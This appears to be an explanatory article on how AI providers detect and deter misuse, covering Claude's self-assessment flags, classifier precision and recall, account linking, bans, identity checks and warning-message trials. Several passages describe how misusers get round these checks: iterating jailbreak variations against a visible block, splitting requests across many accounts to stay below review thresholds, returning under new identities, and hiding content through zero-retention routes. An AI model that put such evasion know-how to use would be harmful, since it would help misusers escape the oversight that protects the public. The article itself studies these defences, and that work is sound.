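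Anthropic trains the skill in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applies the full safety rules to many conversations and writes example assessments, and Claude learns to produce similar ones. Claude is trained only on the text of the assessments, so it doesn't learn to imitate the harmful requests in the conversations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Claude earns points for formatting the assessment correctly, choosing the right flag and categories, reporting refusals accurately, and giving a priority score close to Mythos Preview's.

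The method works better with larger models. Among four model sizes, each set to a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The researchers also removed every example of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested Claude on the missing category. Its recall barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms would be unlikely to do as well on a category missing from its list.

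Claude doesn't have to flag all legitimate security work. An administrator can add a note to the hidden instruction saying that a customer has permission to look for flaws in a named piece of software. If the mail-server request came from such a customer, Claude would let it through, but would still flag an attack on a server that the note didn't cover.

When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which message had triggered the block and try variations until one worked. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment silently and groups the flags by customer each night, which has turned up abuse that its other tools missed. In one case, 凤凰网 reports, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing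 and Exploited Children. In September it led the company to a group that was using Claude to automate romance-and-investment scams.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the same model the attacker has just persuaded to cooperate. A small separate classifier may miss subtleties, but the jailbreak hasn't necessarily affected it. The BELLS result doesn't answer this objection, because the models there judged each prompt separately, without having just answered it. The live-blocking test gives O'Shei some support, since more than half of the attacks got a harmful answer and also escaped a flag. Silent use removes the attacker's feedback but doesn't make the model's judgement more independent. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check, and Anthropic presents self-assessment as one layer among several.

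### Agreement with another classifier isn't recall

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger, prompted classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that the classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of those it labels high priority.

The 78% is the share of conversations flagged by the stronger classifier that self-assessment also flags. 凤凰网 mistakenly reads it as recall, which is the share of truly harmful conversations that are flagged. Suppose 100 conversations are truly harmful and the stronger classifier flags 60 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 60, it catches about 47. It could also catch anywhere from none to all of the other 40, so its recall could be anywhere from 47% to 87%.

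The lower end is a serious possibility, because the two systems probably miss some of the same misuse. Claude learned to make assessments by copying a stronger model, so it wasn't taught to recognise harms that model missed. Some of the 1% counted as false positives may also be real misuse that the stronger classifier overlooked, and some of the agreement may be mistakes both systems make.

Measuring a classifier's recall properly would require finding the misuse it didn't flag. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 randomly sampled conversations to find each harmful one. Developers can instead plant test conversations that they know are harmful, but these measure recall only for the kinds of misuse the developers thought to include.

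### Why most flags are wrong

Take the 78% as real recall for the moment, and suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful. A classifier with 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 78 of the harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 100,000. The general formula for precision is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

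and here it comes to about 0.08%, or one correct flag in every 1,280.

If all the flagged conversations then go to a second check with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it keeps about 70 of the 78 harmful conversations and about 100 of the 100,000 harmless ones. Precision rises to around 41%, but about eight more harmful conversations are missed. The second check can't recover the 22 that the first one never flagged, so designers set the first threshold low.

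This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which may well be false. A lecture on malware or a crime novel might trigger both, and if the second check wrongly confirmed 5% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, about 5,000 would remain and precision would drop below 2%. Building the two checks differently should help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text-reading classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text-reading classifiers. However, they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so this is stronger evidence about misuse that both checks miss than about honest users whom both flag.

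A provider can use a classifier for silent flagging even if it flags too many honest conversations to be used for blocking. With the same numbers, if the first check blocked every conversation it flagged, it would interrupt about 100,000 honest conversations to stop 78 harmful ones. If it flagged them silently, those 100,000 users would get their answers and the second check would filter out the mistaken flags. By comparison, Anthropic's 2026 blocking system, at a refusal rate of 0.05%, would refuse about 5,000 of 10 million requests.

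Someone has to review the flags. At five minutes each, reviewing the first check's flags would take more than 8,000 hours, while reviewing the 170 left after the second check would take about 14. When a single answer could do great harm, a later review may come too late, so providers block flagged requests immediately and accept more false positives.

### A classifier with measured precision

Precision is easier to measure than recall because reviewers only need to check what the classifier flagged. OpenAI published such measurements in November 2026, when it announced an image classifier for child sexual abuse material in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this can't catch new images. The classifier estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse and whether AI may have generated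 it. OpenAI offers it free to vetted organisations.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. The comparison doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out abusive images that both tools missed.

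OpenAI's early partners measured different things. At fal, which hosts image-generation models, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. This is the classifier's precision for high-confidence flags on fal's traffic, and it would be lower on a service with less abuse among its images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which depends on the company's enforcement rules as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit reported detecting 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for one type of image.

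OpenAI (2026) also published a model card describing how it trained and tested the classifier and how to interpret precision. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* because developers of other child-safety classifiers have published nothing comparable. Organisations need such figures to choose a threshold and to decide when a person should review a flag.

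The card also breaks detection down by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that, at the same threshold, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive test images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

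## Monitoring accounts over time, and what follows a flag

The classifiers described so far evaluate a single image, exchange or conversation, and some misuse looks harmless at that level. The person who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show how little one question can reveal.

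Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, contains similar cases. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, draft tender documents and request price quotes. Any office might make those requests, but together they showed an attempt to bring restricted European goods into Russia through other countries, probably for government and defence customers. In another case, a company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company had defrauded its customers by telling them they were talking to real people, but each conversation on its own looked like one from an ordinary role-play app.

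Providers look for such patterns through account-level monitoring, judging a user's activity over many conversations and linking related accounts. Anthropic's self-assessment flags are one input to this monitoring.

### What a memory of earlier requests adds

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether remembering a user's earlier requests helps detect misuse. They started with questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity and had a model rewrite them to be more harmful. They kept only the questions that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong and several capable models agreed on. This left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity, from 4,800 candidates on biology and other topics. They then generated smaller, harmless-looking questions related to each of these, and to questions that models normally answer, and tested whether detectors could tell the two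 groups apart.

The detectors were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, scored 0.60 when it saw one question at a time. Training it on examples of exactly this kind raised the score to 0.76. On ordinary jailbreak prompts, the same training raised its score from 0.71 to 0.89.

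The defence with memory classifies users instead of individual prompts. Each simulated user had made between 10 and 400 requests. For each user, the system kept up to 30 requests that looked most suspicious and gave them to a classifier, which decided whether the user was harmful. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because a busy user's later requests soon push an early warning sign out of a fixed window.

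Memory raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard was the final judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 when the judge was a general model about nine times larger. The larger model was worse on single questions but better at detecting what a set of them had in common. The added overhead is modest, since the system stores only a few requests per user and makes one extra call to the classifier.

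With an AUC of 0.86, the detector still ranks a harmless user as more suspicious than a harmful one about 14% of the time, so a provider couldn't safely ban people on this score alone. False positives also rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's activity. Even the benchmark's harmless questions came from a test of hazardous knowledge, which made detection harder. But the researchers also made it easier by assuming that the provider could trace every request to the right person.

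### Thirty requests from one account, or three

Even a weak classifier can catch a persistent misuser. If it flags each harmful request with probability *p*, and an account makes *n* of them, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1, a user who sends thirty requests has a 96% chance of being flagged at least once, and a user who sends three has a 27% chance. The same formula applies to harmless users, with the false-positive rate in place of *p*. The table uses an invented rate of 1%.

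| Account | Requests | Chance that each is flagged | Expected flags | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuser with one account | 30 | 10% | 3 | 96% |
| One of a misuser's ten accounts | 3 | 10% | 0.3 | 27% |
| Harmless light user | 30 | 1% | 0.3 | 26% |
| Harmless heavy user | 300 | 1% | 3 | 95% |

The heavy user gets as many flags as the misuser. A provider can separate them by the share of requests flagged, which is 10% for the misuser and 1% for the heavy user, unless the misuser also makes many ordinary requests from the same account. With 270 of those, the expected total is 5.7 flags in 300 requests, or 1.9%, which is much closer to the heavy user's 1%. Brown and colleagues encountered the same problem. At some point, a person or a capable model has to read the flagged requests together, because the count isn't enough to tell the two users apart.

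Splitting the work over ten accounts leaves the overall chance of at least one flag at 96%, but each flag is then usually the only one on an account with little other history. If the provider reviews only accounts with two or more flags, the chance that the misuser gets reviewed falls from 82% with one account to about 25% with ten. This is why providers put so much work into linking accounts.

All these figures assume that missing one request doesn't make the classifier more likely to miss the next. Real classifiers have blind spots, so one that doesn't recognise a particular kind of project may miss all thirty requests. In the extreme case, where it flags either everything a person asks or nothing, the chance of catching them stays at 10% however many requests they make. The true figure for thirty requests is therefore probably between 10% and 96%, and a provider would need data on the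 classifier's misses to narrow that range.

### From a flag to a ban

A flag usually leads first to a review. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case on for closer investigation if the user might commit violence. Anthropic blocks its employees from reading the conversations it stores under its 30-day rule unless there is a trigger, such as an automated flag. Even then, only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and the system records each use of that access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

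The mildest response a user sees is a warning. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced one for people who try to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America, it explains the consequences and directs the person to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while keeping specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, then closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Users don't see the detection, but they see the response and learn at once that another attempt will bring a heavier penalty.

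A provider can also throttle an account, limiting how much its owner can use the service. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities*, a commentary on Anthropic's usage policy, lists throttling, suspension and permanent termination as possible consequences. Anthropic lists warnings, suspension and termination. Neither list gives the number of violations that leads to each step, so users can't predict which one to expect. Throttling suits uncertain cases because it slows a possible misuser while disrupting an innocent customer less than a ban would.

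When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Anthropic reversed about 1,000 bans on 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025 and about 1,700 on 52,000 in the second half, roughly 3% each time. In the first half of 2026, the rate was above 10%.

The rise in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake or became more willing to reverse bans. Appeal outcomes don't give the false-positive rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and some misusers do.

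### When a provider goes to the police

Under its published policy, OpenAI notifies law enforcement on its own initiative when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister after the Tumbler Ridge attack that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so it can identify a risk even if a user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Reviewers therefore have considerable discretion. Rijo (2026) reports more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't show how reviewers used their discretion.

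Anthropic's clearest commitment, in its usage policy as quoted by ConductAtlas, is to report child sexual abuse material and attempts to coerce or entice a minor into sexual activity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic counted 12,614 reports from matching images against fingerprints of known material, 2,018 from a classifier for new material, and 193 of other kinds, such as grooming or imminent risk to a child. About 85% of these reports came from matching known images, which leaves a reviewer little to interpret.

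For other dangers, Anthropic's published wording is looser. According to a 2025 help page on government requests, Anthropic may disclose user information if it believes there is an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death, but it doesn't promise to. In the threat report, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", without giving a threshold.

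Police can also ask a provider for user data. OpenAI's policy, in force since January 2026, is to give governments this data only in response to valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

### Coming back under another name

A person whose account is banned can try to open another. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries, including virologists whose work had potential military uses, covert access to Claude. The operators returned within days, and within weeks they were developing the platform using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

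Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in a campaign to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic moved quickly to a second set held in reserve.

OpenAI's system for recognising people who return after a ban can also fail. O'Leary acknowledged that it had missed a second account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whom OpenAI had banned in June 2025. The company found the account only after the attacker's name became public.

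Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country, they can require the account holder to prove who they are, and Anthropic bans those who fail. Most customers never face the check because it comes only after a warning sign, but by then a misuser may already have benefited from the account.

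A verified identity also doesn't always belong to the person typing. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account, so the requests appeared to Anthropic to come from legitimate customers. Other accounts belong to resellers. One reseller account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Even a classifier that remembered every request would have combined these customers' activity, and the harmless requests would have made the harmful ones harder to notice. Criminals can also pass identity checks, as one group in the report did at online exchanges and marketplaces.

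With vetted access, professionals prove who they are in advance, rather than after a flag, and get capabilities that the provider withholds from everyone else. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's programmes for Mythos both work like this. Anthropic came to favour the approach in biology partly because of two users who were redesigning venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Its classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. The same molecules could become painkillers or poisons, and reading the requests would not reliably show which the user wanted. Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities.

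Vetting individual applicants can miss the purpose of the institution they work for. Anthropic's report gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A provider could have verified every one of them, found them all sincere, and still have helped build biological weapons, so it has to judge the institution as well as the applicant. Providers also have to protect their trusted-access programmes, because criminals now try to reach restricted models through them, as well as through AI vendors and evaluators. One group tried more than a dozen ways to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

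### Can monitoring make up for a model that people can jailbreak?

Some people will probably always find ways to jailbreak a model. But if a novice weapon-maker needs help over many steps, as OpenAI hypothesises, a provider might still be able to manage the most severe misuse. Its safeguards could miss some harmful answers, as long as the provider caught the person before the project was complete and then made it hard for them to start again.

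Suppose a project needs 300 harmful answers, a jailbreak gets all of them, and monitoring flags each with probability 0.1. If every flag led straight to a ban, the misuser would lose about 30 accounts, or one for every ten answers. If a new account takes five minutes to open, replacing them would take about two and a half hours. If each account needs a new verified identity, the misuser would need about 30 identities and would risk getting caught each time they bought or forged one. The argument therefore depends at least as much on how hard it is to open a new account as on how well the classifier works.

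The calculation also assumes that bans come immediately, which is hard to arrange. Banning at the first flag would remove nearly every harmless heavy user in the table above, so someone has to review the flags first, and that takes time. Some misuse is over before the review is done. In the threat report, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour. A reviewer the next morning could ban the accounts but couldn't undo the theft or take back the document.

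After a ban, misusers also keep what they have learned and built. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude.

Providers can rely on monitoring most against a novice who needs help over weeks and can't easily get new identities. They can rely on it less against an organised group with many accounts, and least when a few answers are enough to cause harm, so they have to block those answers. Monitoring also can't help much if the classifier can't detect any part of a project, because longer use then brings no more flags.

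### What investigators find, and when

Anthropic's threat report gives the most detailed public picture of what account investigation can do, covering cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of models. The inquiry into the covert research platform began with one request, for help with a grant application on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, which the biology classifier blocked. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military institute, and found a service used by dozens of life scientists, which the block alone would not have revealed.

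Linking accounts can also show a group's other work. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a small Russian team building software for attack drones. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer looking at any one of those eight alone would have had no reason to act.

Users' technical skill is becoming a less useful sign of how much risk they pose. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones mainly in how they organise AI systems to carry out an operation. This orchestration is much easier to see across an account's history than in any one request.

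Investigators catch some operations early and others late. Anthropic removed an operation behind about 70 fake news websites before it had built a real audience. The Yemeni group, by contrast, had already test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The hacktivist had already broken into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets and had taken records on party donors and members.

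Anthropic did not find every case by itself. It identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers who track the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation. Without the tip, Anthropic might not have noticed the account.

Published cases prove that this kind of misuse happens and that investigators can find some of it, but not what share they find. Anthropic detected the cases it describes and then chose which to publish. It writes that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has seen. A company that caught 90% of operations could publish the same report as one that caught 1%.

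Apart from a case of model copying, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards may explain this, and there is some direct evidence for that. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's cyber abilities and moved to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. But Fable 5 came out only in June, so it was available for a small part of the period the report covers, and the report would not include any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

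Anthropic came closer to measurement when it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. Because the search included harmless work, it gives a rough sense of proportion that a set of selected cases can't. But it covers only institutions that Anthropic could identify, and many of the users the company worries about hide their location.

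### Watching for patterns without keeping everyone's data

A provider can't look for patterns in conversations it has deleted, but many banks, hospitals and law firms can't easily let an AI company store theirs. Providers used to resolve this conflict in the customer's favour by agreeing to zero data retention. Under such agreements, Anthropic has still kept the results of its safety classifiers, so it could count an account's flags but not reread the conversations that triggered them.

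The covert research platform sent its users' requests through a service with zero data retention to hide their content, and its users were still reaching Claude by such routes after the bans in May. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, which took effect in June, narrowed this gap in monitoring for its most capable models. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

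Storing conversations for thirty days is enough to catch a hurried misuser, but less useful against a patient one. If the thirty harmful requests from the earlier example come one every ten days, the stored window never holds more than a few of them. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for longer, so flags can still add up over the ten months. But on average 27 of the thirty requests raise no flag, and nearly all of those will be gone by the time a reviewer opens the account. The reviewer would have about three suspicious conversations and little of the context that might explain them.

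Longer storage would help the reviewer, but it would also expose far more harmless conversations to leaks, legal demands and misuse by insiders. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, instead proposes changing who holds the data. Customers can keep activity records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this activity for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

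Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Each part is optional. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention while they waited for it. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November.

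This should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its API key or if an employee is planning an attack, and its security team knows what normal activity looks like there. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that nobody at Anthropic reads the flags, so the customer has to have its own staff review them. Otherwise, the system will keep flagging activity, but nobody will act on it.

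Sending flags to the customer should work much less well when the customer is the misuser, because the warning then goes to the person misusing the model. Anthropic's announcement describes no step that brings in its own reviewers if a customer ignores a flag, so it matters a great deal which customers qualify for this arrangement. A large regulated bank is unlikely to be a front for a weapons programme, but a small company that resells access might be, and some of the users in the threat report reached Claude through such resellers.

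Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI is testing that looks for misuse across related interactions. The data stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal but not the prompts or answers behind it. It would therefore learn of a dishonest customer, whereas a flag sent only to that customer might never reach OpenAI. But OpenAI would have to decide whether to restrict or ban the account without reading what the user wrote, or else ask the customer for the evidence.

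## Deterrence: what makes people give up a misuse attempt

Blocking an answer or banning an account deals with someone who has already tried to misuse a model. Providers also want people to stop after one attempt, or never make one. Deterrence means that a potential misuser decides an attempt isn't worth the trouble or the risk. It differs from prevention, where the person tries and the safeguard makes the attempt fail, and from displacement, where the person moves to another account, model or method.

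Suppose an intruder asks a model for a program that exploits a flaw in a mail server, and the model refuses. The refusal has prevented that answer. If the intruder then drops the plan, the refusal has also deterred them, but if they take the same request to another company's model, it has only displaced them. In both cases, the first provider sees only that the requests stop.

### When an attempt is worth making

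A simple model assumes that people weigh up gains and costs. A person tries to misuse a model if

*G* − *E* − *p* × *F* > *A*

Here *G* is the value of the model's help to someone attempting misuse, *E* is the effort of getting past the safeguards, *p* is how likely they think they are to get caught, and *F* is how bad the penalty would be for them. *A* is the value of their next best alternative, which could be another model, another method or dropping the idea.

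The table uses invented numbers, with *G* = 100, *F* = 200 and *A* = 60.

| Situation | Effort | Perceived chance of getting caught | Expected penalty | What is left of the gain | Does the person try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few safeguards | 10 | 5% | 10 | 80 | Yes |
| Monitoring that nobody knows about, which catches half of all misusers | 10 | 5% | 10 | 80 | Yes |
| Monitoring that the provider announces but runs silently | 10 | 20% | 40 | 50 | No |
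| Refusals with no further consequence | 25 | 5% | 10 | 65 | Yes |

Secret monitoring may well catch someone attempting misuse, but it can't deter anyone from trying, because people act on the risk they perceive. It can start to deter only once it leads to bans and people hear about them, and by then it is no longer secret.

Announced monitoring can deter people who have heard of it and believe it is real, even if it never interrupts a conversation. That belief may fade if their attempts have no consequences. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the monitoring is real and that, if it is, it catches 20% of attempts. The perceived risk of the first attempt is 10%. After ten attempts with no consequence, the user should put the chance that the monitoring is real at about 10%, and the perceived risk of the next attempt falls to about 2%. These estimates should fall more slowly if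 the user knows that a ban can arrive weeks later.

A refusal with no consequence changes only the effort term. That can be enough to deter someone. In this example, the person gives up once *E* reaches 30, and OpenAI hopes to wear down novices this way. But for someone who enjoys the challenge or has software to do the rephrasing, each extra attempt may add almost nothing to *E*.

### Likely punishment deters more than harsh punishment

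Research on crime suggests that people respond differently to a harsher penalty than to a higher chance of getting caught, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review of studies of policing and imprisonment, found consistent evidence that changes in police presence deter crime, but at most a modest effect from lengthening already long prison sentences. The US National Institute of Justice adds that scientists have found no evidence that harsher punishment "chastens" people who have already been convicted, and that prison may make reoffending more likely.

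A review by the research company NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important for deterrence, followed by its speed and then its severity. NSI also cautions that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how much they break rules.

This suggests that an AI provider should try to catch more people and act sooner before it makes penalties heavier. But there are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. First, Nagin's finding on severity concerns sentences that were already long, while a banned AI user may lose only an account that takes five minutes to replace. Going from almost no penalty to a real one could matter a lot. Second, people who fear getting caught partly fear the disapproval of others, which they may face even if the sentence is light. Someone using a throwaway account can lose it without anybody they know finding out.

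Heavy penalties can also backfire. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) models people who use AI for writing and face a detector, such as one a teacher might use. When the penalty is high enough, they edit the text to avoid detection. Some of them then give the AI more of the work than they would have without a detector, because they're going to disguise the text anyway. The model is theoretical and isn't about dangerous requests, but a misuser facing a severe penalty has a similar choice between quitting and putting more effort into concealment.

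### Warnings on a decoy website

Some of the best experiments on online warnings come from Australia, where researchers built a working fitness website called GetFit and advertised it to young men on social media. The site carried an advert for a pornography site that didn't exist. Visitors didn't know they were in an experiment. When they clicked the advert, software randomly sent them either straight to the fake site's front page or to a full-screen warning first. The researchers counted how many clicked "enter" on the front page.

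The first trial, *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021), used a fake site for "barely legal" pornography as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. The second, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The third, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), again used "barely legal" material and compared a threatening message with two therapeutic ones.

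| Trial | Message | People | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 100 | 73% |
| 2021 | Police may trace users' internet addresses | 81 | About 50% |
| 2021 | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| 2022 | None | 102 | 60% |
| 2022 | Sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| 2022 | The same text, with an animated arrest | 249 | 38% |
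| 2024 | None | 100 | About 75% |
| 2024 | One threatening and two therapeutic messages | 374 | 35% to 47%, depending on the message |

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of reviews of crime-prevention programmes, gives these warnings its top rating, "Effective". The effect is large for such a cheap measure, but it's harder to say how much of it comes from fear of punishment.

People who saw a warning could stop there or at the fake site's front page, while the control group could stop only at the front page. In the 2022 trial, 98 of the 177 people who saw the plain text warning went past it. Of those 98, 78% then clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the controls who reached the same page. So the warning's effect came at the first screen, and the people who got past it were, if anything, keener than average. Some of those who left might have left at any screen that required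 an extra click, but none of the three trials included a neutral screen to measure this.

The 2021 trial also tested two warnings that didn't mention the police, one about harm to viewers and one about harm to the people in the pictures. The less effective of these put off 38% of visitors, compared with 27% of controls and about half of those who saw a legal threat. These figures are imprecise, because each harm group had only 65 to 74 people, but they suggest that the threat deterred some people whom an interruption alone would not have. In 2024, however, the therapeutic messages also worked well. A message offering help doesn't raise the perceived risk by much. It may instead make the person reconsider what they want, which lowers *G*, or point to something better, which raises *A*.

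These results probably transfer best to casual AI users who type a harmful request on impulse and then see a notice. The visitors to GetFit had clicked once to reach a site they had just heard of, and they could easily find legal pornography elsewhere. Someone who has spent a month planning a break-in would give up far more by stopping. The trials also measured a single decision, so nobody knows how many of the men who left looked for something similar on another site.

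A warning also has to be believable. Prichard and colleagues cite earlier research in which adolescents gave lower effectiveness ratings than adults to a warning that police might be called, possibly because the adolescents knew more about technology and doubted the warning.

### Millions of warnings on Pornhub

Pornhub tried warnings on a much larger scale. From February 2021, anyone in the UK who searched the site for a term associated with child sexual abuse saw a message saying that such material is illegal and directing them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. From March 2022, a simple chatbot appeared alongside the message. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examines the results up to August 2023, by which time the site had shown about 4.4 million warnings.

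The share of searches that triggered a warning fell during the project, from 0.101% in July 2021, with only the warning in place, to 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot as well. In July 2023, when Pornhub switched the chatbot off for about four weeks, the share was 0.088%. This looks like an effect of the chatbot, but the comparison is rough because the months are a year apart and Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning twice in the weeks before the switch-off. After the chatbot came back, the share wasn't significantly different from its level in the warning-only period, though the researchers had little data for those last weeks.

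Almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues call this the "desist group", but some of these people would have searched only once anyway, and the study had no unwarned group from which to estimate how many. Some of the trigger terms were also ambiguous. In 5,637 sessions, well under 1% of those with warnings, repeated warnings seemed to make no difference. The searches in these sessions were more narrowly focused on abuse material.

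Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and at least 68 calls or online chats with its counsellors. Still, 46 people who might not otherwise have spoken to a counsellor did so, and a count of searches doesn't measure the value of those conversations.

The study can't show how much the warnings deterred people overall, because it has no data from before they began. It also can't measure displacement to other websites or to the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. Many people whose first action was a prohibited search stayed on Pornhub and watched its legal videos, which is about the best alternative one could hope for, but the researchers don't know who later went elsewhere. Private browsing also hides repeat visits, because it makes one person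 look like several.

Pornhub's warnings resemble a chatbot's more than GetFit's do, since real users saw them repeatedly while typing requests. But an AI account is often tied to an email address, a payment card and a history, so a threat of consequences should be more credible to its holder than to an anonymous visitor. The threat is probably less credible to someone who reaches a model through a reseller. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026), a large study of warnings on the dark web, points out that threats to trace people are probably less persuasive there, because users know that tracing is much less likely.

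### Banners on computers that intruders had broken into

Computer intruders seem harder to discourage. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with computers set up for people to break into. After a successful break-in, some of the computers displayed a banner that forbade unauthorised use, stated that the system was monitored and mentioned criminal penalties. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

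The banner made intrusions shorter, but it didn't make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders carry on but limit what they do to reduce the risk of getting caught. The effect on repeated intrusions was weaker on computers with high bandwidth, which fits the decision rule if intruders valued those computers more.

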